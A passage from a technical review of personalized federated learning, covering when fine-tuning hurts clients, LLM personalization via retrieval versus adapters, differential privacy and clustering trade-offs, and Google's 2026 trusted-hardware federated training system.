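The 40 percent on TED talks is probably more a sign that fine-tuning did very little than that it did harm, since purely random changes would lower the measured accuracy of nearly half the clients. Small test sets also make the measurements noisy. If a client has 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 80 percent, its measured accuracy is typically off by about 6 points. But some of the harm is real, since Wu and colleagues found that clients with little data for fine-tuning were the most likely to lose accuracy.

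An average that weights clients by how much data they have can hide losses even more effectively. In the film review task in *pFL-Bench*, FedProx followed by fine-tuning had the highest weighted accuracy for participating clients, at 79.9 percent. With every client counted equally, its accuracy was 58.7 percent, and at the bottom decile of clients it was only 4.2 percent. Plain FedAvg did better on both of these measures, with 76.3 and 44.9 percent. In the handwriting task, by contrast, fine-tuning raised accuracy at the bottom decile from 69.1 to 72.3 percent.

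Choosing better settings doesn't always prevent personalization from hurting some clients. Wu and colleagues found that the learning rate that gave the highest average accuracy was not the one that hurt the fewest clients, so someone has to decide how many harmed clients to accept in exchange for a higher average.

A simple safeguard is to keep a phone's personal model only if it beats the global one on text set aside on that phone. Wang and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for the keyboard. It adds little overhead because the global model is already on the phone. But the comparison is unreliable on phones with very little text, which are also the most at risk of ending up with a personal model worse than the global one.

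Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on kinds of data its owner has not produced yet. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets. As clients fine-tuned for longer, accuracy on their own data rose or held steady, while accuracy on other clients' data fell. Lowering the learning rate, changing fewer parameters and penalizing drift from the global model did not prevent this.

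They attribute this to the last layer of the network, which fits the client's data poorly at first. Its errors cause large changes in the earlier layers, which hold features learned from all clients. They therefore train the last layer alone before training the whole network, so that smaller errors reach the earlier layers. In their tests, this balanced performance on a client's own data and on other clients' data better than the usual fine-tuning methods did.

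A personalized model's weaker performance on other clients' data matters more for some clients than for others. A hospital may soon treat patients unlike its past ones, and a model that performs poorly on them could be dangerous. A keyboard user has less reason to care how well their model predicts a stranger's messages, at least until they start writing about something new.

### Large language models

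A large language model can adapt to a user without any change to its parameters, because the user's data can go into the prompt. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) used seven datasets to compare retrieval, in which software finds relevant items in the user's past data and adds them to the prompt, with fine-tuning, in which each user gets a separately trained adapter.

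| | Average improvement over the model without personalization |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 14.92% |
| Fine-tuning for each user | 1.07% |
| Both | 15.98% |

Fine-tuning worked better for users with more data, so Salemi and Zamani recommend retrieval for users with little data. They did not test federated training, and users who trained their adapters together might have gained more. Language models have improved considerably since 2024, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

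Still, the result weakens the argument for separate parameters. If the prompt includes each person's earlier messages, the two users who continue "see you" differently give the model different inputs, so one model can serve both.

Separate adapters help when clients fine-tune for different tasks. In *FLAME*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 clients 600 training examples from one of four tasks, which included judging the mood of tweets and answering questions about a text. All clients used the same small Llama model.

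| Adapters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared adapter (FedAvg) | 73.6% |
| Each client's own, trained alone | 78.5% |
| Three earlier personalized methods, including FedALT | 78.7% to 79.1% |
| FLAME | 80.9% |

The shared adapter did worst, which agrees with the sensor and school results from 2022. More surprisingly, the three earlier methods gained little from sharing, beating training alone by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the typical variation between repeated runs. Comparing a personalized method only with FedAvg, as some papers do, would have shown a gain of five points.

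FLAME groups clients with similar adapters and lets each client combine its own adapter with those of its group and the other groups. It beat training alone by 2.4 points, so sharing can still help. But good partners were easy to find in the test because exactly three clients had each task. All the methods Xiang and colleagues list train adapters, which leaves open whether a few examples in the prompt would have worked as well.

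### Why the results are hard to trust

Researchers differ in how they divide data among simulated clients. According to *pFL-Bench*, one paper split a handwriting collection among 205 clients, and another split the same collection among 539. For a commonly used set of color photographs, some researchers gave each client only a few classes, while others drew each client's mix of classes at random.

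The benchmark itself used random mixes for the photographs and the film reviews. On the photographs, personalized methods had the clearest advantage when the mixes were most uneven. Part of that advantage probably comes from how the researchers split the data, as in the early studies. Wu and colleagues object in particular to studies that sort data into artificial groups and then use it to test a method for finding groups.

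The same problem appears in work on language models. In another experiment with eight clients, Xiang and colleagues compared a random division of each task with one in which, for example, one client had only positive tweets and another only negative ones. FLAME's lead over a single shared adapter, on a score for overlap with the correct answer, was 8.6 points with the random division and 13.9 with the uneven one. But with the uneven division, a model that always answers "positive" would be perfect for the first client and useless to almost anyone else.

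Tuning is another source of doubt. *pFL-Bench* used about 13,000 runs to search for the best settings for every method. Phones can't run a search that large, and few have enough data to tune their own settings. When Wu and colleagues tuned settings separately for each Stack Overflow client, accuracy was lower than with common settings. Separate tuning did help the brain-imaging clients, which had far more data.

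Even a thorough search for settings may work better for some methods than for others. In the handwriting test, a model trained on pooled data reached only 74.5 percent accuracy, almost ten points below FedAvg. Pooled training is normally close to the best that a single model can do, so the settings chosen for it were probably unsuitable.

Companies with many devices can get around the tuning problem by trying settings on many phones and collecting only the scores, as Google did for its keyboard. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple first built its federated system to evaluate and tune software on devices, mainly to personalize it, and later added federated training of neural networks. Researchers without access to such a system have to rely on simulations.

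Many studies also test only clients that took part in training, although most phones never do. This can hide very poor results for new clients, such as Ditto's accuracy of 2.2 percent for new writers. That figure is somewhat unfair to Ditto, because the Ditto paper does not say how a new client should use the method. The benchmark ran the algorithm exactly as published, which left new clients without a useful personal model, but a developer could give them Ditto's global model. When new writers first fine-tuned on their own data, Ditto reached 57.0 percent, still far below the 84.9 percent of FedAvg with fine-tuning.

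## Can personalization and privacy be had together?

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of many updates, and differential privacy limits how much any one client can change that total. Both suit a single global model, because the server needs only an average to train it. Personalization is harder to combine with them because it depends on how a client differs from the others, and both methods hide those differences.

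Part of the conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy. If $\delta$ is zero, the factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ that limits one person's influence becomes $e^{g\varepsilon}$ for a group of $g$ people. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five people can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. A shared model with this guarantee can't reliably learn a habit that only those five people have, however it is trained, but it can still learn one that a thousand people share.

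### Forming groups without identifying clients

In many methods that train one model per group of clients, the server chooses the groups. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) describes a common version, in which the server assigns each client to the group whose representative model is closest to the client's own parameters. Secure aggregation prevents this because it hides each client's parameters from the server. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this also makes it hard for the server to detect malicious updates.

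*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) proposes a way to partly hide clients' updates from a server that compares them by the angle between them. All clients first apply the same secret transformation to their updates, such as shuffling the entries into a new order, which leaves the angles unchanged. But the server still learns which clients resemble each other, and a single client working with the server could reveal the transformation.

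In IFCA, clients choose their own group, so the server only needs to know the group's number. Even this could be sensitive if the groups correspond to languages or illnesses. Clients can hide it by sending one entry per group, with zeros in all but their own. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 3 and 9, and only B belongs to the second group. They send (5, 0), (0, 3) and (9, 0) with every entry masked, and the server learns only the totals, 14 and 3. But secure aggregation protects little when a group has only one member. Here, the server learns B's exact update, 3, though not that it came from B.

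*EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate scheme that hides both the updates and the group numbers and filters out suspicious updates. With ten groups instead of one, a client sends roughly ten times as much data and does roughly a hundred times as much computation. Users also have to trust a separate center that hands out the keys.

### Small groups and noise

The noise that differential privacy requires depends on the most one client can add to the sum, so it stays the same however many clients there are. If the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.0001 in an average over 10,000 clients and 0.01 in an average over 100, which is 100 times as large. Sampling error grows only tenfold, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients. Dividing clients into groups therefore reduces accuracy more with differential privacy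 than without it.

The groups don't have to split the privacy budget, because each client contributes to only one group's model. Each group's sum needs the same noise as a single global model's would. But a client's choice of group also depends on its data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing*, add noise to that choice too, which uses part of the budget and sends some clients to the wrong group.

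The test used 1,000 simulated clients with pictures of clothes, rotated by a different angle for each group of clients. About 100 clients took part in each round. A trusted server added the noise, and the privacy guarantee covered all of a client's data.

| Accuracy | Four equal groups, $\varepsilon=2$ | Four equal groups, $\varepsilon=8$ | Three unequal groups, $\varepsilon=2$ | Three unequal groups, $\varepsilon=8$ |
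|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 60.9% | 62.7% | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| One model per group (IFCA) | 62.7% | 65.4% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| IFCA with rebalancing | 65.7% | 67.5% | 61.3% | 63.8% |

Separate models beat a global model when the groups were equal in size but did worse when they were unequal. Yang and colleagues explain that nothing controls how many clients end up in each group, so some models average too few updates. The true group sizes can't be the whole reason, since the smaller groups in the unequal test had about 25 clients per round, as many as each of the equal groups. The number of models probably mattered too, because the researchers chose either two or four and the unequal data had three groups.

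Their remedy, rebalancing, moves randomly chosen updates from large groups to small ones until every group has a minimum number. Some clients then help to train the wrong model, but the averages contain less noise. On Shakespeare's speaking roles, which have no built-in groups, rebalancing improved IFCA at every privacy level they tested, but IFCA then beat the global model only when privacy was fairly strong. At $\varepsilon = 4$, IFCA with rebalancing reached 13.4 percent accuracy and the global model 4.5 percent, but at $\varepsilon = 16$ IFCA reached 16.3 percent and the global model 17.5. All of these accuracies are far below the 54 percent that McMahan and colleagues had set as a target on similar data without privacy.

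*Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi, 2024) doesn't assume a trusted server. Each client adds noise before sending anything, to protect each individual record in its data, but this noise makes it hard to tell which clients are similar. In the first round, clients therefore train on all their data in one batch, which makes their updates much less noisy, and the server groups the clients by these updates. Later, each client chooses the group model with the lowest loss. The method suits organizations with thousands of records better than it suits phones, and it doesn't fit secure aggregation because the server has to see each client's noisy update.

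### Who loses accuracy

Noise and clipping also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They reduced the number of eights in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. Ordinary training reached 97 percent accuracy on eights and 99 percent on twos. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, accuracy fell to 77 percent on eights and 98 percent on twos.

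Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on eights at 93 percent, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, and their gradients were large because the network had not yet learned them. With both clipping and noise, these gradients remained more than 100 times the clipping limit, so clipping cut them to about the size of the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap.

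This experiment protected individual images in ordinary training. In federated learning, clipping usually applies to a client's whole update, so a client with unusual data could lose influence in the same way. In the researchers' own federated test, on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, the private model was almost as accurate overall as the ordinary one. It did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as well for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. The last group mostly typed emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was easy to predict. In their introduction, the researchers write that users with bigger vocabularies lose the most, but this matches only part of the result.

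Later tests confirm that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on the rare one. On two datasets about people, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy.

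Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, repeated such comparisons on several datasets and found that the effect depended on the data and the performance measure. An earlier study had suggested that the gap appears mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing new settings for private training often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap. Searching for new settings also leaks some information about the data.

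Other remedies also have drawbacks. *SoK* (2023), a review, describes setting a separate clipping limit for each group, which requires knowing who is in which group. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) samples the training data so that rare groups count for more. This narrowed the gap, but on a collection of face photographs it lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points.

### What stays on the device needs no noise

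Personalization can make up for some of these losses. In Yu and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, adapting a shared model trained with differential privacy sharply reduced the number of users who did better with a model trained only on their own data. The adaptation needs no noise to protect the user from the server, because the result never leaves the device.

Researchers call the formal version of this idea the billboard model. The server publishes a shared part that satisfies differential privacy, and each user privately combines it with their own data. This guarantees joint differential privacy, which means that even if all the other users pool everything they receive, they can learn little about the remaining user's data. The guarantee does not cover that user's own model, which can reveal a great deal if the user shares it.

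*Differentially Private Model Personalization* (Jain, Rush and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a model with a shared layer and a private head for each user. Training alternates between users fitting their heads to the current shared layer and a central computation improving that layer, with noise added. The guarantee protects all of a user's data from the other users, but it assumes that a trusted party or a cryptographic protocol runs the central computation.

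Their theorem covers linear models in which each input has $d$ numbers, the shared layer reduces them to $k$, and each of $n$ users has $m$ examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors in the answers, the excess error is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{d^3k^5}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} + \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{m}$$

The first term is the error that privacy adds, and it falls to a quarter when the number of users doubles. The second is the error from fitting a head to one user's data. It depends on the small number $k$ instead of $d$ and includes no privacy noise.

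Jain and colleagues simulated 50,000 users with only 10 examples each. Each input had 50 numbers, which a shared layer reduced to 2. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 5, their method had about the same error as training without privacy, and much less error than a private global model or models that users trained alone. But the simulated data suited the method perfectly. A single global model is easy to beat if users' heads vary around zero, as in the theorem, because the best one predicts nearly zero for everyone.

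*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) brought this closer to real federated learning. Jain and colleagues' version improves the shared layer by optimizing over many users' data at once, whereas in the newer one each user calculates a gradient, and the server clips the gradients, averages them and adds noise. Under comparable conditions, the privacy term in the error is smaller by a factor of about $dk$, which would be 100 in the simulation above. The theory also allows users' inputs to differ more, though it still applies to linear models.

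In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022), Bietti, Wei and colleagues model each user's parameters as the sum of a shared part and a personal part, with a setting that determines how fast each part learns. They study when a user should rely on the shared part at all. The server adds noise only to the shared part. As in Jain and colleagues' work, this protects all of a user's data from other users, but not from the server, which receives gradients without noise.

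To isolate the cost of privacy, they considered $N$ users who all need the same parameters. Without noise, such users should share everything. With noise, their bound favors local learning once each user has more than roughly

$$n = \frac{N(N-1)\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}$$

examples, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the gradients, $G$ the limit on their length and $d$ the number of shared parameters. Suppose there are 10,000 shared parameters, $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.0001 and $\sigma$ equals $G$. With 1,000 users, local learning is better from about 11 examples each. With 10,000 users, it takes about 1,100, because noise matters less in a larger average. The formula ignores constants, but it suggests that avoiding noise is a stronger reason to personalize for small populations than for millions of phones.

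In an experiment with 500 Stack Overflow users, each with at least about 300 training documents, a mixture of shared and personal learning did best when no noise was added for privacy. With noise, models that relied heavily on the shared part quickly got worse, and mostly personal ones did best. Personalization helped less with handwritten digits, where users have more in common. A neural network with shared early layers did very badly when only the personal part was trained, because the shared layers kept their random starting values. Users have to give up some privacy to learn features that none of them could learn alone.

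### When the people to protect are patients

These guarantees treat each client as one person. But a hospital has thousands of patients, and its participation may be public anyway. In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore protect each record within an organization from the server, the other organizations and anyone who later obtains the organization's personal model. Protecting records from people who obtain the personal model changes the result, because that model now needs noise too.

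A hospital that trains alone then has no privacy advantage over one that shares. Sharing even reduces the effect of the noise, because each hospital's noise is independent and partly cancels out in the average. On the roadside sensor data from the early multi-task experiments, local models beat FedAvg when no noise was added for privacy, but FedAvg could beat them once every client added noise.

Several popular methods also lost ground. Fine-tuning stops benefiting from the averaged noise as soon as the local steps begin. Ditto's second model requires extra passes over the data, and IFCA has to test every group's model on the data, so both spend more of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues got better results from mean-regularized multi-task learning, which pulls each client's only model toward the average of all clients' models with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. In a simple estimation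 problem, the best strength is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{DP}^2}{n^2}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values between clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single sample and $\sigma_{DP}^2$ the variance of the privacy noise added to the sum of $n$ samples. Without privacy noise, this matches the best $\lambda$ for Ditto, which was 0.4 for the hospital with 25 samples. If the noise doubles the variance of that hospital's own average, $\lambda^*$ rises to 0.8 and the shared estimate's weight rises from 29 to 44 percent. Stronger privacy therefore calls for less personalization here, the opposite of what Bietti and colleagues found. The two results are consistent, because Bietti and colleagues leave the personal part free of noise.

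On four datasets, this method did at least as well as both local training and FedAvg, except under the strictest privacy, where FedAvg could be better. However, the comparison did not count the privacy budget used to choose $\lambda$. In simulations of the estimation problem, trying about ten values could use enough of that budget to cancel the advantage. Liu and Smith (2023) say in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* that the method still led to their first-place entry in a US-UK prize challenge on privacy technology.

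Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that when clients form very different groups, pulling them all toward one average works badly, and clients first need to be placed in the right group. Liu and colleagues had partly anticipated this by forming groups in the first 5 percent of rounds and then pulling each client toward its own group's average.

### Which methods fit the privacy tools

A personalization method works with secure aggregation if the server needs only sums. It works well with differential privacy if those sums cover many clients and the personal part of the model can stay private.

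| Methods | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy | Main source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Ditto, APFL | Works as in FedAvg | Noise in the global model only | Little, unless the personal model also needs protection |
| Per-FedAvg, pFedMe | Works, since the server averages updates | Noise in the shared model only | Little beyond the usual noise |
| FedPer, FedRep, FedSA-LoRA | Works for the shared part | Noise in the shared part only | Little beyond the usual noise |
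| FedALT | Works if each client subtracts its own adapter from the total | Noise in the total | System design |
| IFCA | Needs a slot for each group | More noise per group, and the choice of group needs protection | Mathematics for the noise, design for the slots |
| Grouping by the server, MOCHA | Conflicts, since the server uses each client's update or model | Without a trusted server, each client must add its own noise | Both |

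Newer methods increasingly aim to simplify what clients send to the server. *FlatLand* (2026) sends only shared parameters, unlike methods that also send similarity tables or group assignments. Some methods accept more noise so that clients need to trust the server less. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026), clients add the noise themselves to protect individual training examples.

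Sending fewer parameters does not guarantee privacy. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that private information is harder to infer from part of a model, especially if the personal part handles the sensitive features. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, found some support for this with motion-sensor data. Keeping some layers private protected better against attempts to infer users' attributes or participation than adding local noise did. But FedPer and FedRep share the early layers, whose gradients can reveal whole images or the words in a text, so they still need secure aggregation and noise for those layers.

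The conflicts that come from system design can be solved, although some solutions take substantial resources. Encryption can hide group numbers, and trusted hardware could compare updates without showing them to the company. Neither reduces the noise that a small group needs, because that noise protects people from anyone who sees the finished model.

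## What do deployed systems do now, and what does "federated" mean today?

Google, Apple and Meta have all built federated systems that train on people's phones. The best documented is the one behind Google's keyboard, whose "global" models each cover a single language. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report separate results for an English model and a Japanese one. Splitting users by language is a simple form of grouping that needs no clustering algorithm, because the language each person types in is already known.

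### Google's keyboard and its privacy budgets

According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Gboard's language models support next-word prediction, proofreading, and typing by sliding a finger across the keys. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists uses outside the keyboard, including the detector for "Hey Google" and suggested replies in Google Messages.

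Privacy protection is stronger in some products than in others. For the feature that helps Android users select text, the phones themselves added small amounts of noise. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) concede in *Federated Learning in Practice* that this noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google could only test whether the model had memorized its training data. For more than thirty Gboard language models, the server added the noise, which gave a formal guarantee but required users to trust the server to add it.

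Google often states these guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which replaces $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with a single number, $\rho$. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one device's data,

$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 1$$

where $D_\alpha$, the Rényi divergence, measures how different the two sets of likely results are. A smaller $\rho$ means more privacy. If one device can change a total by at most $c$ and the server adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $\rho = c^2/2\sigma^2$. With $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, $\rho$ is 0.125. Releasing two such totals with independent noise costs 0.25, because the values of $\rho$ simply add up. This makes zCDP convenient for training that takes thousands of rounds. A standard formula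 converts it back:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The thirty-odd Gboard models had a $\rho$ between 0.0144 and 1.86. In the older terms, $\varepsilon$ was between 0.994 and 13.69, with a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. These budgets cover everything a device contributes to a model, but an $\varepsilon$ of 13.69 guarantees almost nothing by itself.

### Apple and Meta

Among companies, Apple's published work is most clearly about personalization. Daly and Xiao credit the system that Paulik and colleagues described with producing models for personalized speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard.

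Meta's system, Papaya, trains a shared model without organizing phones into rounds. In Google's older system, the server gathers a group of phones and waits for enough of them to finish. In Papaya, each phone uploads its update when it is ready, and the server adds it to the current model with a suitable weight. Slow phones therefore don't hold up fast ones, but some updates are based on an out-of-date model.

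Outsiders can check little of this. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a design paper from Google, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues note that Apple had published neither its phone code nor its server code. They add that Meta's Papaya uses protected hardware to add up the updates but gives outsiders no way to verify it, and that Google had published much of its own code but nobody outside the company could confirm that its servers were running it. The descriptions of Apple and Meta therefore come from a competitor.

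For Google, the public evidence on personalization is the 2019 fine-tuning study. The keyboard models in the later papers are shared ones.

### Three definitions

The 2017 announcement, the 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues and the 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues each define federated learning differently.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Mobile phones | Any clients, including organizations | Any clients |
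| What they produce | A shared prediction model | A solution to a machine learning problem | A solution to a machine learning problem |
| Where the raw data is | On the phone | Stored locally, never transferred | Not specified |
| What the server receives | Updates | Updates meant for immediate aggregation | Not specified |
| What clients control | Not specified | Not specified | Their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize it |

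Federated learning's founders committed to keeping data on devices and training one shared model. The 2019 definition no longer required one shared model, so personalized methods counted as federated learning too. The 2024 definition lets data leave the device. Instead, a "complete" system "should enable clients to maintain full control over their data" and give users appropriate transparency and control.

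The new definition better describes what users presumably want, which is protection from misuse of their data rather than a particular division of labor between phone and server. But it is much harder to apply. Anyone could test the older rule by asking whether raw data left the phone, whereas "full control" and "appropriate transparency" come in degrees, and a system can fall short of "complete" and still be federated. Daly and colleagues say they didn't want to draw a hard line between what is and isn't federated learning. They add that the label has never been enough to describe a system's privacy, which has to be spelled out in each case.

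All six of them worked at Google, and the definition fits the system Google was designing at the time. Their reasons may still be sound, but other researchers and regulators don't have to adopt the new meaning.

### Why Google wanted a new definition

One reason was that users couldn't verify what happened on the server. The keyboard models' formal privacy guarantee depended on Google adding noise there, which users had to take on trust. Having the phones add the noise removed the need for that trust, but made the models less accurate for the same level of privacy and did not stop attacks with fake devices.

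Phones were also hard to coordinate. Daly and colleagues describe federated learning across phones as "often possible but seldom easy". The server has to decide when to stop waiting for a group of phones, and a small change in how quickly they respond can make an otherwise successful round fail. Engineers then can't easily tell a real fault from an ordinary timeout. Waiting for groups also complicates tests of new settings, because phones that should be independent affect each other's results.

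The third reason was model size. Phones could train models of about 10 to 20 million parameters at most, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Daly and colleagues thought that even methods that train only a small part of a model would not make it feasible to train models with billions of parameters on phones.

Not all of these reasons require data to leave the phone. In the version of federated learning that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues described in April 2024, phones still calculated the gradients, then encrypted them and sent them to protected hardware, which summed them and added the noise. That would have let outsiders verify the server's work while the training text stayed on the phones. Moving the text itself helps with coordination and may help with size.

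### How the 2026 system works

The hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Google uses two commercial versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's version is designed to withstand attacks by the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report containing a fingerprint of the program the machine started with. A remote user can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of published code.

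Google first used this approach in production for statistics, not for training models. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced a way to find words that the keyboard didn't know yet, and InfoQ (2025) reported that it covered more than 900 languages. Google then extended the system to training, which it announced in a Google Research post on October 2, 2026. A model is now trained as follows:

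1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. Google puts the program into an access policy, together with the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it, and publishes the policy in a public log.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in protected hardware. It checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it to ordinary storage. It then has nothing more to do.
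4. When training starts, a protected machine asks the key service for the decryption keys. The key service checks the machine's attestation and releases the keys only if its software matches the policy.
5. The machine runs the program and shares the work with other protected machines, after checking their attestations too. It calculates the gradients, combines them and adds the noise.
6. Google receives only what the program releases, which should be a model with differential privacy. An example in the paper includes a limit on $\rho$ of 0.58, above which the program stops with an error.

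Without the public log, Google could show one policy to auditors and another to a particular phone. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, who designed the key service, explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) that a phone uploads data only if the log contains the policy it received.

The key service also has to prevent Google from repeating a step. If Google could run the same round of training twice with fresh noise, it could learn more about the data by comparing the two results than from either one alone. Suppose a program saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may restart only from the progress it saved in rounds 200 to 205, because an earlier restart would release the model from round 200 a second time. The key service keeps its record of which restarts are allowed in the same protected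 memory as the decryption keys, so wiping the record also destroys the keys.

Google can keep part of the program secret if that part processes each user's data separately and the public part then limits each user's influence and adds the noise. The guarantee holds whatever a user's data looks like, so it still holds if the secret part has changed that data.

### What Google gained

In the older system, each phone trained on its own data in whichever rounds the server happened to select it. Now the program has all the uploads before training begins and can schedule them as it likes. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on keyboard models:

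| | Earlier system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model, 3,000 rounds** | | |
| Devices or uploads used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time with phones involved | 38 days | About 6 days |
| **English model, 5,000 rounds** | | |
| Most rounds that could use one device's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a $\rho$ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
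| **English model in a live test** | | |
| Privacy budget ($\rho$) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the Japanese figures, about 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the older system's 38 days of training, but only 24 percent of them contributed. The server never gave 20.5 million of them anything to do, and another 6.5 million started at least once but never finished. Phones that were often idle, or idle at unpopular hours, had a better chance of taking part. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads about equally, and most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. This removes one source of bias that had affected federated training from the beginning, but not the bias toward people who type more or leave the feature switched on.

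The even schedule also explains the privacy gain. If training can use a phone's data eight times, the noise has to hide eight contributions. If it can use the data only three times, spaced far apart, it needs little more than half as much noise for the same privacy.

In the live test, each version of the keyboard went to 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed were about the same with the new and old models. The test therefore supports a claim of equal quality with a smaller privacy budget and faster training, rather than the better accuracy claimed in the paper's abstract. The new model was also the best of several that Google tried, so the comparison slightly favors it.

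The new model's budget is one third the size, but $\varepsilon$ falls by less than half because it depends mostly on the square root of $\rho$. With the same $\delta$ as in the earlier keyboard models, the formula above gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Ignoring $\delta$, an observer who began with even odds that a device took part could become at most 99.1 percent sure with the new model and 99.98 percent sure with the old one. These limits describe the worst case, in which the observer already knows everyone else's data, and real attackers usually learn far less. The new guarantee is stronger, but still not strong by itself.

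So far, Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. That is about seven times the size of the keyboard model it described in 2019, but phones could already train models that large. Training ran on as few as 14 machines, without the graphics processors that larger models need. Server-side training plausibly makes large models possible, but these results don't test that.

### Does the data have better protection?

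The strongest argument for the new system is that it requires less trust in Google. The company's older servers could have skipped the noise without any user knowing. Now anyone can read the policies and check that the programs add noise, even without owning a phone that takes part. Fake devices are also much less useful to a dishonest operator, because protected hardware adds all the noise in one place instead of relying on each client to add a share. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this change as "shifting the trust from the server operator to the hardware and the auditable code".

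On the other hand, the founders had promised in 2017 that training data would stay on the phone, and it no longer does.

| | Earlier system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | An update | Encrypted training data |
| What keeps Google from reading it | Secure aggregation, where used | Protected hardware and the key service |
| Who can check the server's noise | Nobody outside Google | Anyone who can read the code |
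| What an attacker gets if the protection fails | Updates | The training data itself |

Researchers outside Google had raised this concern about similar designs before the 2026 system existed. A 2024 article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, points out that sending even encrypted datasets to a central TEE, "unlike FL", places significant trust in that hardware. It recommends combining the two approaches and leaving the data where it is. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *ExclaveFL*, go further and argue that federated learning doesn't need hardware that keeps data secret. If the data never leaves its owner, the hardware only has to prove that everyone ran the right program, so leaks from the hardware matter less than they do in Google's design, which depends completely on secrecy.

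That secrecy has known gaps. Cheu and colleagues say that their system does not yet prevent side-channel leaks, in which an operator learns something from the length of encrypted data, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use. Eichner and colleagues point out that AMD's hardware encrypts the same content at the same place in memory the same way every time, so the operator can see whether a value has changed without being able to read it. An operator who worked out the noise this way could subtract it from the model.

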